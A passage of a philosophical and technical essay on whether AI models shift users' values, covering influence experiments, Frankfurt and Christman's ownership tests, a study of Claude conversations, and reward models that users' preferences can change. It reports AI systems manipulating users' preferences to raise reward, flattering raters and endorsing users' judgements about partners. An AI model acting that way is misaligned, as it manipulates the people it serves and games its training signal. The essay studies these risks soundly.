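| Thinking partner | General values | Reading AI-written text | One task later | Yes |
| Moral persuasion | Eight particular acts | Neutral chat | 14 to 16 days later | No |
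| Writing assistant, 2023 | Social media | Writing unaided | Same session | No |

Rahman and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention, in which an idea that someone has just been thinking about influences their next judgement and then the effect fades. On this view, the conversations brought personal goals to mind for a few minutes but gave no one a reason to rank them higher permanently. The persuasive chatbot did give reasons, which people can remember and use again. An earlier intervention that Rahman and colleagues cite also fits this explanation. It lasted 30 minutes and was designed to make people care more about others, and researchers could still detect its effects four weeks later.

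But the difference in results may also come from how the experiments tested people. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time, so participants could have remembered their revised answers. The thinking-partner experiment used a new dilemma and new questions in every round, so participants could rely less on memory. Rahman and colleagues might have found a lasting change if they had asked about the job offer again after two weeks, and Teng and colleagues might have found none if they had used new acts. If regression explains the later ratings in Hong Kong, the results also differ less than they appear to.

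Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast persuasion by people because a chatbot can tailor its arguments precisely. They cite earlier work in which conformity to other people's opinions disappeared within about three days. This is the least supported of the explanations, because the earlier work used different tasks and their own experiment included no human persuader.

A single experiment could test most of them. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues or one that only raises considerations, then give everyone the old case and a new one two weeks later. If people retain the arguments, the chatbot that argues should have the larger effect on both cases. If they instead remember the answers, both chatbots should affect only the old case.

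Whether these changes last matters for feedback between people and software, because the two equations in the previous section assume that they do. If people's priorities return to normal after a conversation, the changes will accumulate only if people talk to the software again before they recover, or if repetition makes the changes last. None of these experiments tested repeated use over months. Even a brief shift can have lasting consequences. If the woman accepts the job on the evening when advancement seems most important, she will have moved to the other city by the time her usual priorities return.

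### What random assignment can separate

Random assignment is the best available test of separability by intervention, but only when researchers vary what the software favours. The writing-assistant experiment did this most cleanly, because its two assistants differed only in the side they took. The two groups of users ended up with different attitudes to social media on average, so over a few minutes their attitudes were not separable by intervention from the priorities of the software that helped them write.

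The evidence about values is less direct. Rahman and colleagues varied whether people had a conversation, not what the model emphasised. Their result shows that talking to these models changed reported priorities for a while, but not that a model with a different emphasis would have changed them differently. Testing that would require randomly varying the emphasis of the replies, as in the experiment proposed in the previous section.

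All these results are averages over groups, so we can infer little from them about any one person. For example, 45 percent of people called social media good after using the favourable assistant, compared with 35 percent without it. Ignoring sampling error, this means that at least 10 of every 100 people who used the assistant gave that answer because of it. The number may be higher, because the assistant could also have put off some people who would otherwise have approved of social media. We can't tell from the data who these people were. For the same reason, an average effect of zero in the third round of the thinking-partner experiment is compatible with lasting changes in some people, if others changed in the opposite direction.

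Even when researchers measure each person's views before and after using a chatbot, they cannot observe what that person would have thought that day without it. Asking people doesn't solve this problem either. At the end of their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought of social media before they began to write. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by about 14 percent of a standard deviation, so some people seem to have remembered the opinion it suggested as one they already held.

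## Tests of ownership by endorsement and history

Asking a person whether a value is her own isn't enough to find out, because she may remember a suggested opinion as one she already held and sincerely call it hers. A value can also be her own even if it came from someone else. Most people would call a daughter's honesty her own even if she learned it from her parents. Philosophers have therefore looked for other tests, some based on how a person regards a value now and others on how she came to have it.

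### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. A person has a second-order volition if she wants a particular desire to move her to act. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* retells the example of a psychologist treating drug addicts who might want to feel a desire for drugs, so that she can understand her patients, without wanting to take any. She has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

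An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's claim that such a man can meaningfully say he is moved by "a force other than his own". Applied to values, the test is whether the woman with the job offer wants her concern for a senior title to move her. The concern is hers if she is glad to act on it, no matter who mentioned titles first, but not fully hers if she wishes she could ignore it.

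In 1975 Gary Watson objected that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. If the woman's concern for the title becomes hers when she endorses it through a higher desire, she seems to need a third desire to endorse that one, and so on. Either the series never ends, or it ends with a desire that counts as hers for no reason.

Frankfurt replied that a person can stop reflecting without stopping arbitrarily. Someone who adds up a column of figures may check the sum only once because she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In later work he said that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no wish to change her attitude towards it. This seems a fair answer to the regress, since everyone has to stop reflecting somewhere, and a person without doubts has no reason to go on. But someone who checks her sum on the same faulty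 calculator will also be confident, so confidence doesn't show that the sum is right.

The manipulation objection is roughly that a man passes Frankfurt's test even if a hypnotist gave him both his love of money and his complete satisfaction with loving it. Frankfurt accepted this, with a qualification. If the manipulator intervenes from moment to moment, the victim is a puppet. But if the manipulator gives him a stable character and then leaves him alone, the man can be as responsible for his actions as anyone else, because nobody chooses all the causes of their own character.

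Frankfurt is right that outside causes are unavoidable, but that doesn't make them all equally harmless. Good parents leave a daughter able to question what they taught her, while the hypnotist removes the man's doubts along with his old desires. Frankfurt's qualification may also matter for software. A woman who asks a model about one job offer is unlike a puppet, but someone who consults it before every decision is closer to the case Frankfurt excluded.

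### Asking how the value developed

John Christman proposed a test in 1991 that looks at a desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which come to this:

1. The person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
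3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) considers adding history to the test a crucial advance on earlier theories like Frankfurt's. The hypnotised man now fails the test because hypnosis kept him from reflecting. The test also allows someone to like a value and still object to how she got it. For example, the woman might be happy to care about salary until she learns that a recruitment agency paid for replies that emphasise it.

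The second condition covers influences that prevent reflection, but an adviser can also influence people by giving them things to reflect on. Suppose every reply puts career first. When the woman later asks herself whether that was reasonable, she will draw on considerations from those replies, and she may conclude that career deserved to come first. She has thought carefully and has not deceived herself, so she meets all three conditions.

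It also matters when she reflects. A man might lose a racial prejudice after years of working with people he used to despise, even though his younger self would have resisted the change. Counting the younger self's verdict would mean that his tolerance is not his own, which seems wrong. But if only his later verdict counts, any influence that changes a person's standards will be judged by the standards it produced. Mele points out that Christman's rationality condition applied only to past reflection, and reports that Christman wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too. That requirement would exclude someone who can no longer think clearly, but not someone who thinks clearly about one-sided material.

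In later work, Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a value after sustained reflection. A review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the person doesn't have to be able to give the value up. A father who could not stop loving his children can therefore still be autonomous. Sustained reflection also protects better against a slanted conversation, since the woman can think again a month later, talk to a friend, or spend a week in the other city. It helps less if she goes back to the same model each time.

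Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a test of this kind appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Software, unlike parents, often keeps a transcript, which partly solves this problem. The woman doesn't have to remember how the conversation went if she can count the sentences about her career and about her partner, though she can't learn from the transcript how much those sentences affected her.

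### Sour grapes and step counts

Both tests can miss a value that someone formed because her options were limited. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the term adaptive preference formation for what happens in the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. This happens without the person noticing. Elster distinguished it from character planning, in which someone deliberately learns to enjoy what is possible. For example, a runner who loses a leg can set out to love swimming without deceiving herself about running.

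The fox passes Frankfurt's test, because he is satisfied with disliking the grapes. He may pass Christman's too, since the change spared him frustration and he might not have resisted it. Elster looks at what else was available. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as someone lowers the branch, his dislike depended on their being out of reach. If he has tasted them and still dislikes them, his dislike probably didn't depend on that. Software can produce the same effect by leaving options out. Someone who believes she has only two choices may stop caring about anything that neither offers.

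The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, tells of two people on holiday who skipped the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits, which are wristbands that count steps. Value capture happens when three things are true:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. Something in her surroundings presents an explicit version of a value, typically a simplified or numerical one.
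3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that area of life.

Learning a value from someone else is not enough for value capture. A friend taught Nguyen to appreciate jazz, but he went on to find his own reasons for loving it. A person captured by a number stops checking whether it still serves their real aim, so someone who uses it as a rough guide and checks now and then is not captured.

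The endorsement test misses capture because a captured person can endorse the value wholeheartedly. Nguyen's example is a capitalist who is "all-in for money", whose values have been simplified but do not conflict. Christman's test can miss capture too. People often buy a Fitbit hoping the score will motivate them, so they would not resist the process that shaped their values if they attended to it. Nguyen thinks the problem is the content of the value. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs, and his trips left him happy and rested. People find values that suit them by living with them and adjusting them, but institutions design their metrics to stay the same for everyone.

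Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong. He says in a note that he is undecided about whether it violates autonomy, although the article's abstract calls deliberating about one's values "a core process of our autonomy". So his account is better at identifying values that a person has never adapted to her own life than at establishing whose values they are.

One variety, which he calls application capture, would be particularly hard to detect in experiments. Someone may still describe her values as before but apply them by a new standard. A woman who says she wants "a good life together" might come to judge every plan by the couple's joint income. Her answers to a values questionnaire might not change, because such questionnaires cover general standards.

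### Three versions of the job offer

Suppose that in each of three versions of the case, the woman ends up giving her career more weight and is content with that.

In the first version, the model gives her a good argument. It points out that she calls her own ambition selfish but admires the same ambition in her sister. She thinks about this and decides that she has been too hard on herself. In the second, she talks to the model for several weeks, and every reply says more about her career than about her partner, without arguing that her career matters more. In the third, she mentions that she always volunteers for difficult projects and minds when colleagues take the credit. The model replies that recognition seems to matter to her. Recognition has mattered to her for years, but she had never put that into words.

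| Test | Good argument | Quiet emphasis | Value put into words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Christman | Hers | Depends on whether she would have resisted | Hers, if she really held it before |
| Elster | No problem in itself | A problem if it hid an option | A problem if she formed it for lack of alternatives |
| Nguyen | No capture if she weighs it for herself | Usually no capture | Capture if the phrase replaces a richer value |

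The tests agree most about the argument. She knew that the model was giving her a reason, she compared it with her own judgements, and she could have rejected it. An argument can still be dishonest or one-sided, but the person who receives it can at least examine it.

Frankfurt's test gives the same result for all three versions, so it can't explain why the second seems worse. Christman's test can, but its result depends on how the woman would react, so it could differ between two women who had identical conversations. If someone showed them the sentence counts, one might say that the replies were unfair to her partner and that she would have objected. The other might just as easily say that she had neglected her career for years and needed to hear more about it.

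For Elster, it matters whether the emphasis hid anything from her. Perhaps her employer would let her work from home three days a week, and the model never suggested asking. If she decides that living with her partner was never very important, but the concern returns when she hears about working from home, she had adapted to a needlessly narrow choice. She may also have adapted in the third version, coming to prize recognition in years when she saw no chance of a settled relationship.

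Nguyen's account differs most from the others on the third version. Quiet emphasis usually doesn't meet his definition, because it gives her no explicit standard to adopt. But a ready-made phrase can replace a value that she has never put into words. "Recognition" may stand for a love of hard problems, a wish for fair credit and a hope of impressing her father. If she accepts the word as it is and starts comparing job titles, she has lost something, even though the value came from her. If she answers that she cares about the hard problems, she has used the phrase to clarify what she values. This is easier with a chatbot than with a Fitbit, because the wearer can't change how a Fitbit counts steps.

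The third version is also hard to distinguish from the second, because recognising an old value and accepting a new suggestion may feel the same to her. Evidence from before the conversation would help. If she was volunteering for difficult projects before she used a chatbot, the model probably described a value she already held.

### Looking for inauthentic judgements in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to apply a test of authenticity to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They count people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are "inauthentic to their values", or their actions don't fit their values. Following Schwartz, they define values as deeper principles that apply across situations. In their example, someone knows that a forest is ecologically important,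 but a conversation with an AI pressures him, without his noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override its protection, or the reverse. Anthropic's summary of the study gives an example close to the job offer, in which someone thinking of leaving a job begins to put titles or pay, which she wouldn't normally prioritise, above things she actually values, such as creative fulfilment.

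A single transcript rarely shows what a user valued beforehand. The researchers therefore measured "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI. At the severe level, a user does this systematically, for instance by saying they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. One confident answer from the AI can be enough for a moderate rating. In an example from the rating instructions, a user wants to study art, their parents want them to study engineering, and the AI says the parents are right.

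The instructions also exclude collaborative learning from what counts as distortion, along with cases where the AI asks questions that help users clarify their values, offers several perspectives, reassures someone in a crisis, or agrees with a judgement the user has already made. For example, if a user asks what a good person would do for a friend in an abusive relationship and works out an answer through the AI's questions, the rating should be "none".

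These exclusions are sensible, and they treat two versions of the job offer correctly. Putting her value into words counts as clarification, and so does a good argument if the model leaves the conclusion to her. But the measure would probably miss the quiet emphasis, because she never asks the model for a verdict and the instructions generally treat subtle influence as mild when the user keeps her own authority. Sharma and colleagues define inauthentic judgement partly through unconscious pressure, but they mostly measure open delegation.

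The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little relevance, such as coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. It found severe potential for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 of all conversations (roughly 700 in the sample), for distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent of those about software development.

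In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. Claude most often judged other people in the user's life, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Anthropic concludes that users voluntarily hand over their judgement and that Claude goes along with this.

In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true of all three kinds. A crude endorsement test would therefore count the resulting judgements as the users' own. But a thumbs-up is a quick reaction to a conversation, whereas Frankfurt's test depends on whether someone wants a desire to move her. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a robust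 wish to defer to others, which they don't consider harmful in itself.

Some users changed their minds after acting. The researchers describe around 50 instances in which people used Claude's drafts or coaching to message partners, relatives or people they hoped to date. Many then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people disowned what they had done, much as the unwilling addict does. However, the messages often led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and people regret even authentic messages that go badly. Regret over a message that had worked would be stronger evidence that the message was not the sender's own.

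A lack of regret also proves little. Most of the users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed kept believing them and still rated those conversations highly.

The regret also concerned actions rather than values. Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where a user had clearly adopted an inauthentic value judgement. They report below-average ratings for such cases in the other set of conversations, yet they could not find any positive examples when they developed the classifier for them. Those ratings deserve little weight until someone explains where the cases came from.

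Most of the study's other limits concern what a single transcript can show. The researchers measured potential for harm and could not follow users from one conversation to the next. A user might change her priorities over two months without ever saying so, or ask for a blunt verdict and then ignore it. She might also delegate a judgement and get back the answer she would have reached anyway.

An AI model, Opus 4.5, also did the rating. It gave the same rating as a human labeller in 74 percent of 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96 percent, but the scale has only four levels, and the comparisons covered just 50 conversations, which is too few to check a category this rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 300 of the screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 370 false cases, more than half of the severe value-judgement cases in the sample. Sharma and colleagues warn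 against treating the rates as precise.

Two of the four authors, including Mrinank Sharma, who conducted the analysis, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two were at the University of Toronto, and one of them was also at the ACS Research Group. The findings do not flatter the company, so its interests seem unlikely to have produced them. But the authors had to decide where help ends and distortion begins, and a stricter or looser line would have changed the rates. They have published their instructions, so others who had the conversations could apply them to different chatbots or redraw the line.

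### Whether "authentic" needs an earlier self

Calling a judgement "inauthentic to their values" assumes that the person already has values for it to depart from. This is a modest assumption for a single decision, because people have fairly stable value hierarchies, and the priorities behind one evening's choice may not match them. If the woman has put relationships first for ten years, puts her title first for one evening, and returns to her old ranking by the weekend, we can call the evening's judgement out of character without supposing that she has a hidden true self.

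The assumption fails when the hierarchy itself changes. If being authentic meant matching one's earlier values, nobody could authentically acquire a new one, and the man who lost his prejudice would have been more himself when he had it. The earlier self is not a pure standard either, since parents, schools and perhaps years of ranked feeds helped to form it. And where a person's preferences had gaps that reflection could fill in several ways, there may be no earlier answer to compare with. (Comparing her values with what they would have become without the model is a different matter, because it requires a baseline rather than an earlier self.)

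Sharma and colleagues seem to recognize this difficulty. They say that each person must discover their values, which suggests that the values already exist, but they also call values "participatory", which suggests that people partly make them. The woman could be discovering her values in the third version of her case and partly making them in the first.

None of the philosophical tests requires a complete earlier self. Frankfurt's requires only the present self, Christman's requires someone who can reflect on how a value developed, and Nguyen's depends largely on how life goes once the person lives by the value. Quante proposes that accounts of autonomy should start from a default that holds unless there is a reason to challenge it. On this approach, the woman's new priority is hers unless something specific counts against it, such as lopsided replies she would have objected to, an option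 the model left out, or a phrase she adopted without asking whether it fitted. This seems more workable than trying to prove that each value is authentic, and it doesn't treat every change as suspect.

It does assume that she can recognise a good challenge, which requires some values, memories and habits of thought that the model didn't supply. That is a safe assumption about an adult who has used chatbots for a few years, but less safe about someone who had talked to one since early childhood, because the chatbot might have helped to form most of what she would use to judge its influence.

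## Formal models of values that a machine can change

A developer who doesn't want to impose any values might build an assistant whose only objective is to serve each user's own. If the assistant's replies change those values, it can score well either by giving the woman with the job offer what she already cares about or by changing what she cares about to match what it gives her.

Much work on personalisation leaves out the possibility that the software itself changes the user's preferences. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, considers an agent whose user changes preferences at most K times in T rounds. It proves that the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T if the agent never learns from feedback on its actions, but at most in proportion to K if the agent updates after its first mistake following each change. *PEARL* (2026) tests a learning method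 on simulated users, three-quarters of whom change their preferences quickly and then settle. In both papers, the preferences change independently of what the software does. Software built on that assumption would treat a change it had caused as new information about the user and adapt to it.

### Reward functions that change

A reward function gives a number to each combination of situation, action and result, according to how good it is. Developers commonly train software to collect as much reward as possible, and they usually assume that one fixed function represents what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed function with a set of functions, one for each state of mind the user could be in.

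The model has states s (the user's outside situation, such as an offer and its deadline), actions a that the software can take, and a set of possible states of mind θ for the user. A transition rule gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the software's action. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward when action a turns situation s into s′, as judged by someone in state of mind θ. θ includes beliefs and moods as well as values, but here it can stand for the user's current values.

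Suppose the assistant talks to the woman twice. If it gives only neutral replies, her values stay the same and each conversation is worth 5 (an invented number) to her. If it spends the first conversation talking up her career, she starts the second with new values.

| | First conversation | Second conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral replies, by her unchanged values | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Influence, by her old values | 3 | 1 | 4 |
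| Influence, by her new values | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Influence, by the values she holds at the time | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The last three rows describe the same two conversations. The influence made her worse off by her old values (4 instead of 10), but better off by her values at the end or by those she held at each moment. Whether the assistant should have influenced her therefore depends on which values are used to evaluate the outcome, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the model cannot be used to settle that choice. They call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no single way of acting is best by every set of values the user could come to have.

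### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria a designer might use. The third column shows how each applies to the two conversations, assuming that the woman's values would have stayed the same without the assistant's influence.

| Criterion | Who judges | Influence her? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her values at each moment | Yes, 12 against 10 | Rewards making users easier to please |
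| Final reward | Her values at the end | Yes, 15 against 10 | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | No, 4 against 10 | Can lock in values she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The values she would have had without the system | No, 4 against 10 | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Her values at each moment, but the system must not alter their course | No | May rule out almost any action |
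| Myopic | Her present values, one step at a time | No, 3 against 5 | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | Values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | No, her old values count against it | Often allows only inaction |

The last criterion, whose name is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, requires the system to do at least as well as inaction when judged by every reachable set of values. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be made better under one set of values without becoming worse under another.

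Two of the paper's examples show how reasonable criteria go wrong. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if a feed shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100, so under real-time reward the feed should convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Judging by Bob's initial values would protect him, but if he starts as a believer, the feed should keep him a believer under the same criterion, and convert him again if he loses interest.

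The paper's other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that a system loyal to someone's initial values can have a reason to change them. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would hate it. By his initial values, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every day at −10.

Planning over a shorter period does not reliably help either. In the woman's case, an assistant that plans only one conversation ahead compares 3 for influencing her with 5 for staying neutral, and stays neutral. One that plans two ahead compares 12 with 10 and influences her. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of values and no way back to the first. If the long-run average reward can be higher after the change than without it, real-time reward favours causing the change once the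 system plans far enough ahead. The opposite happens with clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses trust later. A feed that plans over a short period shows it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

Developers already use similar criteria. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over a long period roughly uses real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on ratings that people give after reading its replies is closer to final reward, and the model can gain from flattering the raters or hiding information from them. These similarities suggest that developers may reward influence without having decided to.

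Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight criteria either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their small invented examples show that each criterion can fail, but don't prove that every possible criterion must. The model also can't directly represent a wish to change, such as the woman's hope that she will come to care less about status, because rewards depend on actions and situations, not on moving from one set of values to another. A criterion that took such wishes into account might do better, though someone would still have to decide what to do when a person's earlier and later wishes conflict.

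We cannot decide from the mathematics whether the system should influence the person, because the same numbers can describe different situations. If we replace the conspiracy theories with physiotherapy that a patient dreads at first and later values, the model can stay the same, but most people would want the system to influence him.

### Measuring departures from a baseline

Several of these criteria require knowing what would have happened without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already proposed a way to estimate this before a company releases a new recommender:

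1. Take old records of what users saw and what they chose, and train a model to infer their preferences and predict their next choices.
2. Use the model to simulate how the users' preferences would move under the new recommender.
3. Simulate how the same preferences would move if a recommender picked items at random. These "natural preference shifts" are the baseline.
4. For each item users choose under the new recommender, subtract its value by their baseline preferences from its value by the preferences the recommender has given them.

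An article that is worth 9 to a user under the preferences the feed has induced, but only 1 under her baseline preferences, adds 8 to the measured departure. The researchers made the same comparison with users' initial preferences. They then trained a recommender to maximise the sum of the chosen items' three values, under users' current, initial and baseline preferences.

The test used simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Their preferences started near 130 degrees, but users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The table gives the value of the items the users chose over ten steps.

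| Judged by | Short-sighted recommender | Far-sighted recommender | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Baseline preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but by showing users things that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. It also left engagement about 30 percent lower, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that many companies would not accept voluntarily. The large increase in the sum is weak evidence by itself, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. Plots of users' preferences are better evidence, because they show that the preferences stayed closer to both their starting point and the baseline.

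A real company can't look up its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the training using only a model learned from past choices. The recommender's true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model estimated these as 15.15 and 7.17. A company relying on it would have chosen the better recommender but estimated the other's sum at more than twice its true value.

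These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. Its rule for how users' preferences change comes from work in economics, and real people may not follow it. The preferences it models are also momentary tastes for content, so a feed could pass the test while slowly changing what its users value.

### Whether a neutral baseline exists

One can object that no baseline is neutral. A random feed is an unusual environment that exposes people to things they would never look for. In the simulation, it also moved users, towards the region opposite the one the other recommenders had pushed them to. Similarly, removing one woman's assistant does not show what she would have been like in a world without such software, because her friends and employer would still use it.

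The choice of comparison can even reverse the result. Suppose that after a month with the assistant, the woman gives her career a weight of 0.6. She would have given it 0.4 with no help, 0.5 after reading random articles, and 0.7 after talking to an ambitious friend. The assistant has raised the weight compared with no help or random articles, but lowered it compared with the friend.

One reply is that influence is always relative to some baseline. A drug trial can compare a new drug with a placebo or with the usual treatment, and either result is informative if the researchers report which comparison they made. Another reply is to use several baselines. If the weight had reached 0.9, it would have been above all three baselines, so the assistant's influence would be upward relative to any of them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) suggests choosing a baseline to suit the setting,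 such as a human tutor for educational software.

These replies seem adequate for measuring influence, but they don't show that departing from a baseline is bad. The values of a man addicted to gambling, for instance, might get worse without any software, and an assistant that helped him stop caring about gambling would move him away from the baseline by design. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they present a large departure as a reason to investigate. The measure is more useful as a warning sign than as an objective, because a system that keeps people on their expected course also prevents them from improving on it.

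### Values or mistakes

The baseline test infers preferences from choices by assuming a rule that connects the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on such a rule. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors:

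behaviour = p(R)

Behaviour alone does not determine both the planner p and the reward function R, much as a product of 12 does not determine whether the two numbers multiplied are 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour.

Suppose the woman usually chooses whichever option a conversation has emphasised. Perhaps she values her relationship most but emphasis sways her. Perhaps she values exactly what she chooses and never makes a mistake. Perhaps she values the opposite and always makes the worst possible choice. Or perhaps she values nothing and acts from habit. All four accounts predict the same behaviour. Better records can help to trace influence in a feedback loop, but even randomised experiments can't by themselves show which of these accounts is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer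 already knows what she would do in every situation, including every experimental one.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour. "She values whatever she does" and "she values nothing and does this anyway" need almost nothing beyond that minimum. The sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify how strongly emphasis sways her and when. Preferring the simpler explanation therefore tends to favour the absurd ones.

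We can't even use it to tell whether she loves her partner or hates him. If we take the sensible explanation, reverse everything she values, and have her planner aim for the worst result instead of the best, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. This part of the argument is a proof, provided the programming language can express such reversals briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. The researchers support it by pointing out that a full account would need a lot of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

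To infer values, one has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A common one is noisy rationality, which means that people choose options with a probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is an option's value to them and β measures how reliably they choose what they value. If the woman chooses a career-friendly option over a relationship-friendly one 73 percent of the time, the difference in value is

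ln(0.73/0.27)/β ≈ 1/β

She values the first option 1 more than the other if β = 1, and 1 less if β = −1. Assuming that β is positive, so that people tend to choose what they value, is enough to determine which option she prefers. But the method also assumes that her errors are random, which is false if she makes the same error every time. If emphasis always pushes her towards the job, the method will count that push as part of her values.

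Researchers can instead build particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future. They can also look at how a decision is made. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his cards are better. If she were a program, researchers could look inside it to see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if they know what the program's variables stand for, and nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

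Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what it is reasonable for a person to do, which observation alone cannot establish. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they already share many of these assumptions, which limits how much scepticism the result justifies. The test in which a judge receives a reliable probability also makes such an assumption, that she will act on her values once her estimate is right. Still, the result means that data alone cannot separate a person's values from her mistakes, even if nobody has influenced her.

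Influence makes the problem harder. If the woman takes the job after a month of slanted replies, she may be acting on new values, or against old ones she still holds. The researchers propose that software overrides someone's values when it puts her in a situation where her actions score badly by her own reward function. This definition requires knowing that function and has no natural default. A system that could make her perfectly rational but doesn't would also count as overriding her values.

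A system that is nearly sure of a person's values could still have a reason to override them. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10. Changing her behaviour is worth 9.5 if she still has her old values, but 100 if she has adopted new ones that are very easy to satisfy. If the system gives the new values a 1 percent probability, the expected value of changing her behaviour is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so the system should change her behaviour.

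Some recent work rejects the search for a fixed reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people construct preferences from memories, social context and their sense of who they are, rather than having preferences that exist before behaviour and cause it. A method that assumes constant preferences will fail when someone who chose rock music starts choosing electronic music, although she may just have changed her mind. The criticism is fair, but a system that serves her still has to distinguish a change of mind from a lapse. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements are unstable over time, argues that this depends on why their answers changed. The earlier answers may be the better guide if people later stopped considering all the information, but the later answers are better if people have since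 worked out what they think.

### Conditions on acceptable change

Kanwal and Tran do not try to choose one judge. They let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet limits on how it may change her. Their model divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and abstract values. It also keeps beliefs separate from preferences, so it can distinguish learning what the new job pays from coming to care more about pay. They propose five conditions:

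1. Inner coherence: the system should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
2. Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
3. Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
4. Epistemic integrity: her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

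The first two are weak on their own. A system could reduce the conflict between the woman's career and her relationship by making her care less about her partner. Personal growth can also increase conflict for a while, as when a man starts to doubt a prejudice he has always acted on. Reflective endorsement evaluates influence by her final values, so influence that leaves her satisfied passes. The same happens when philosophers test ownership by endorsement alone.

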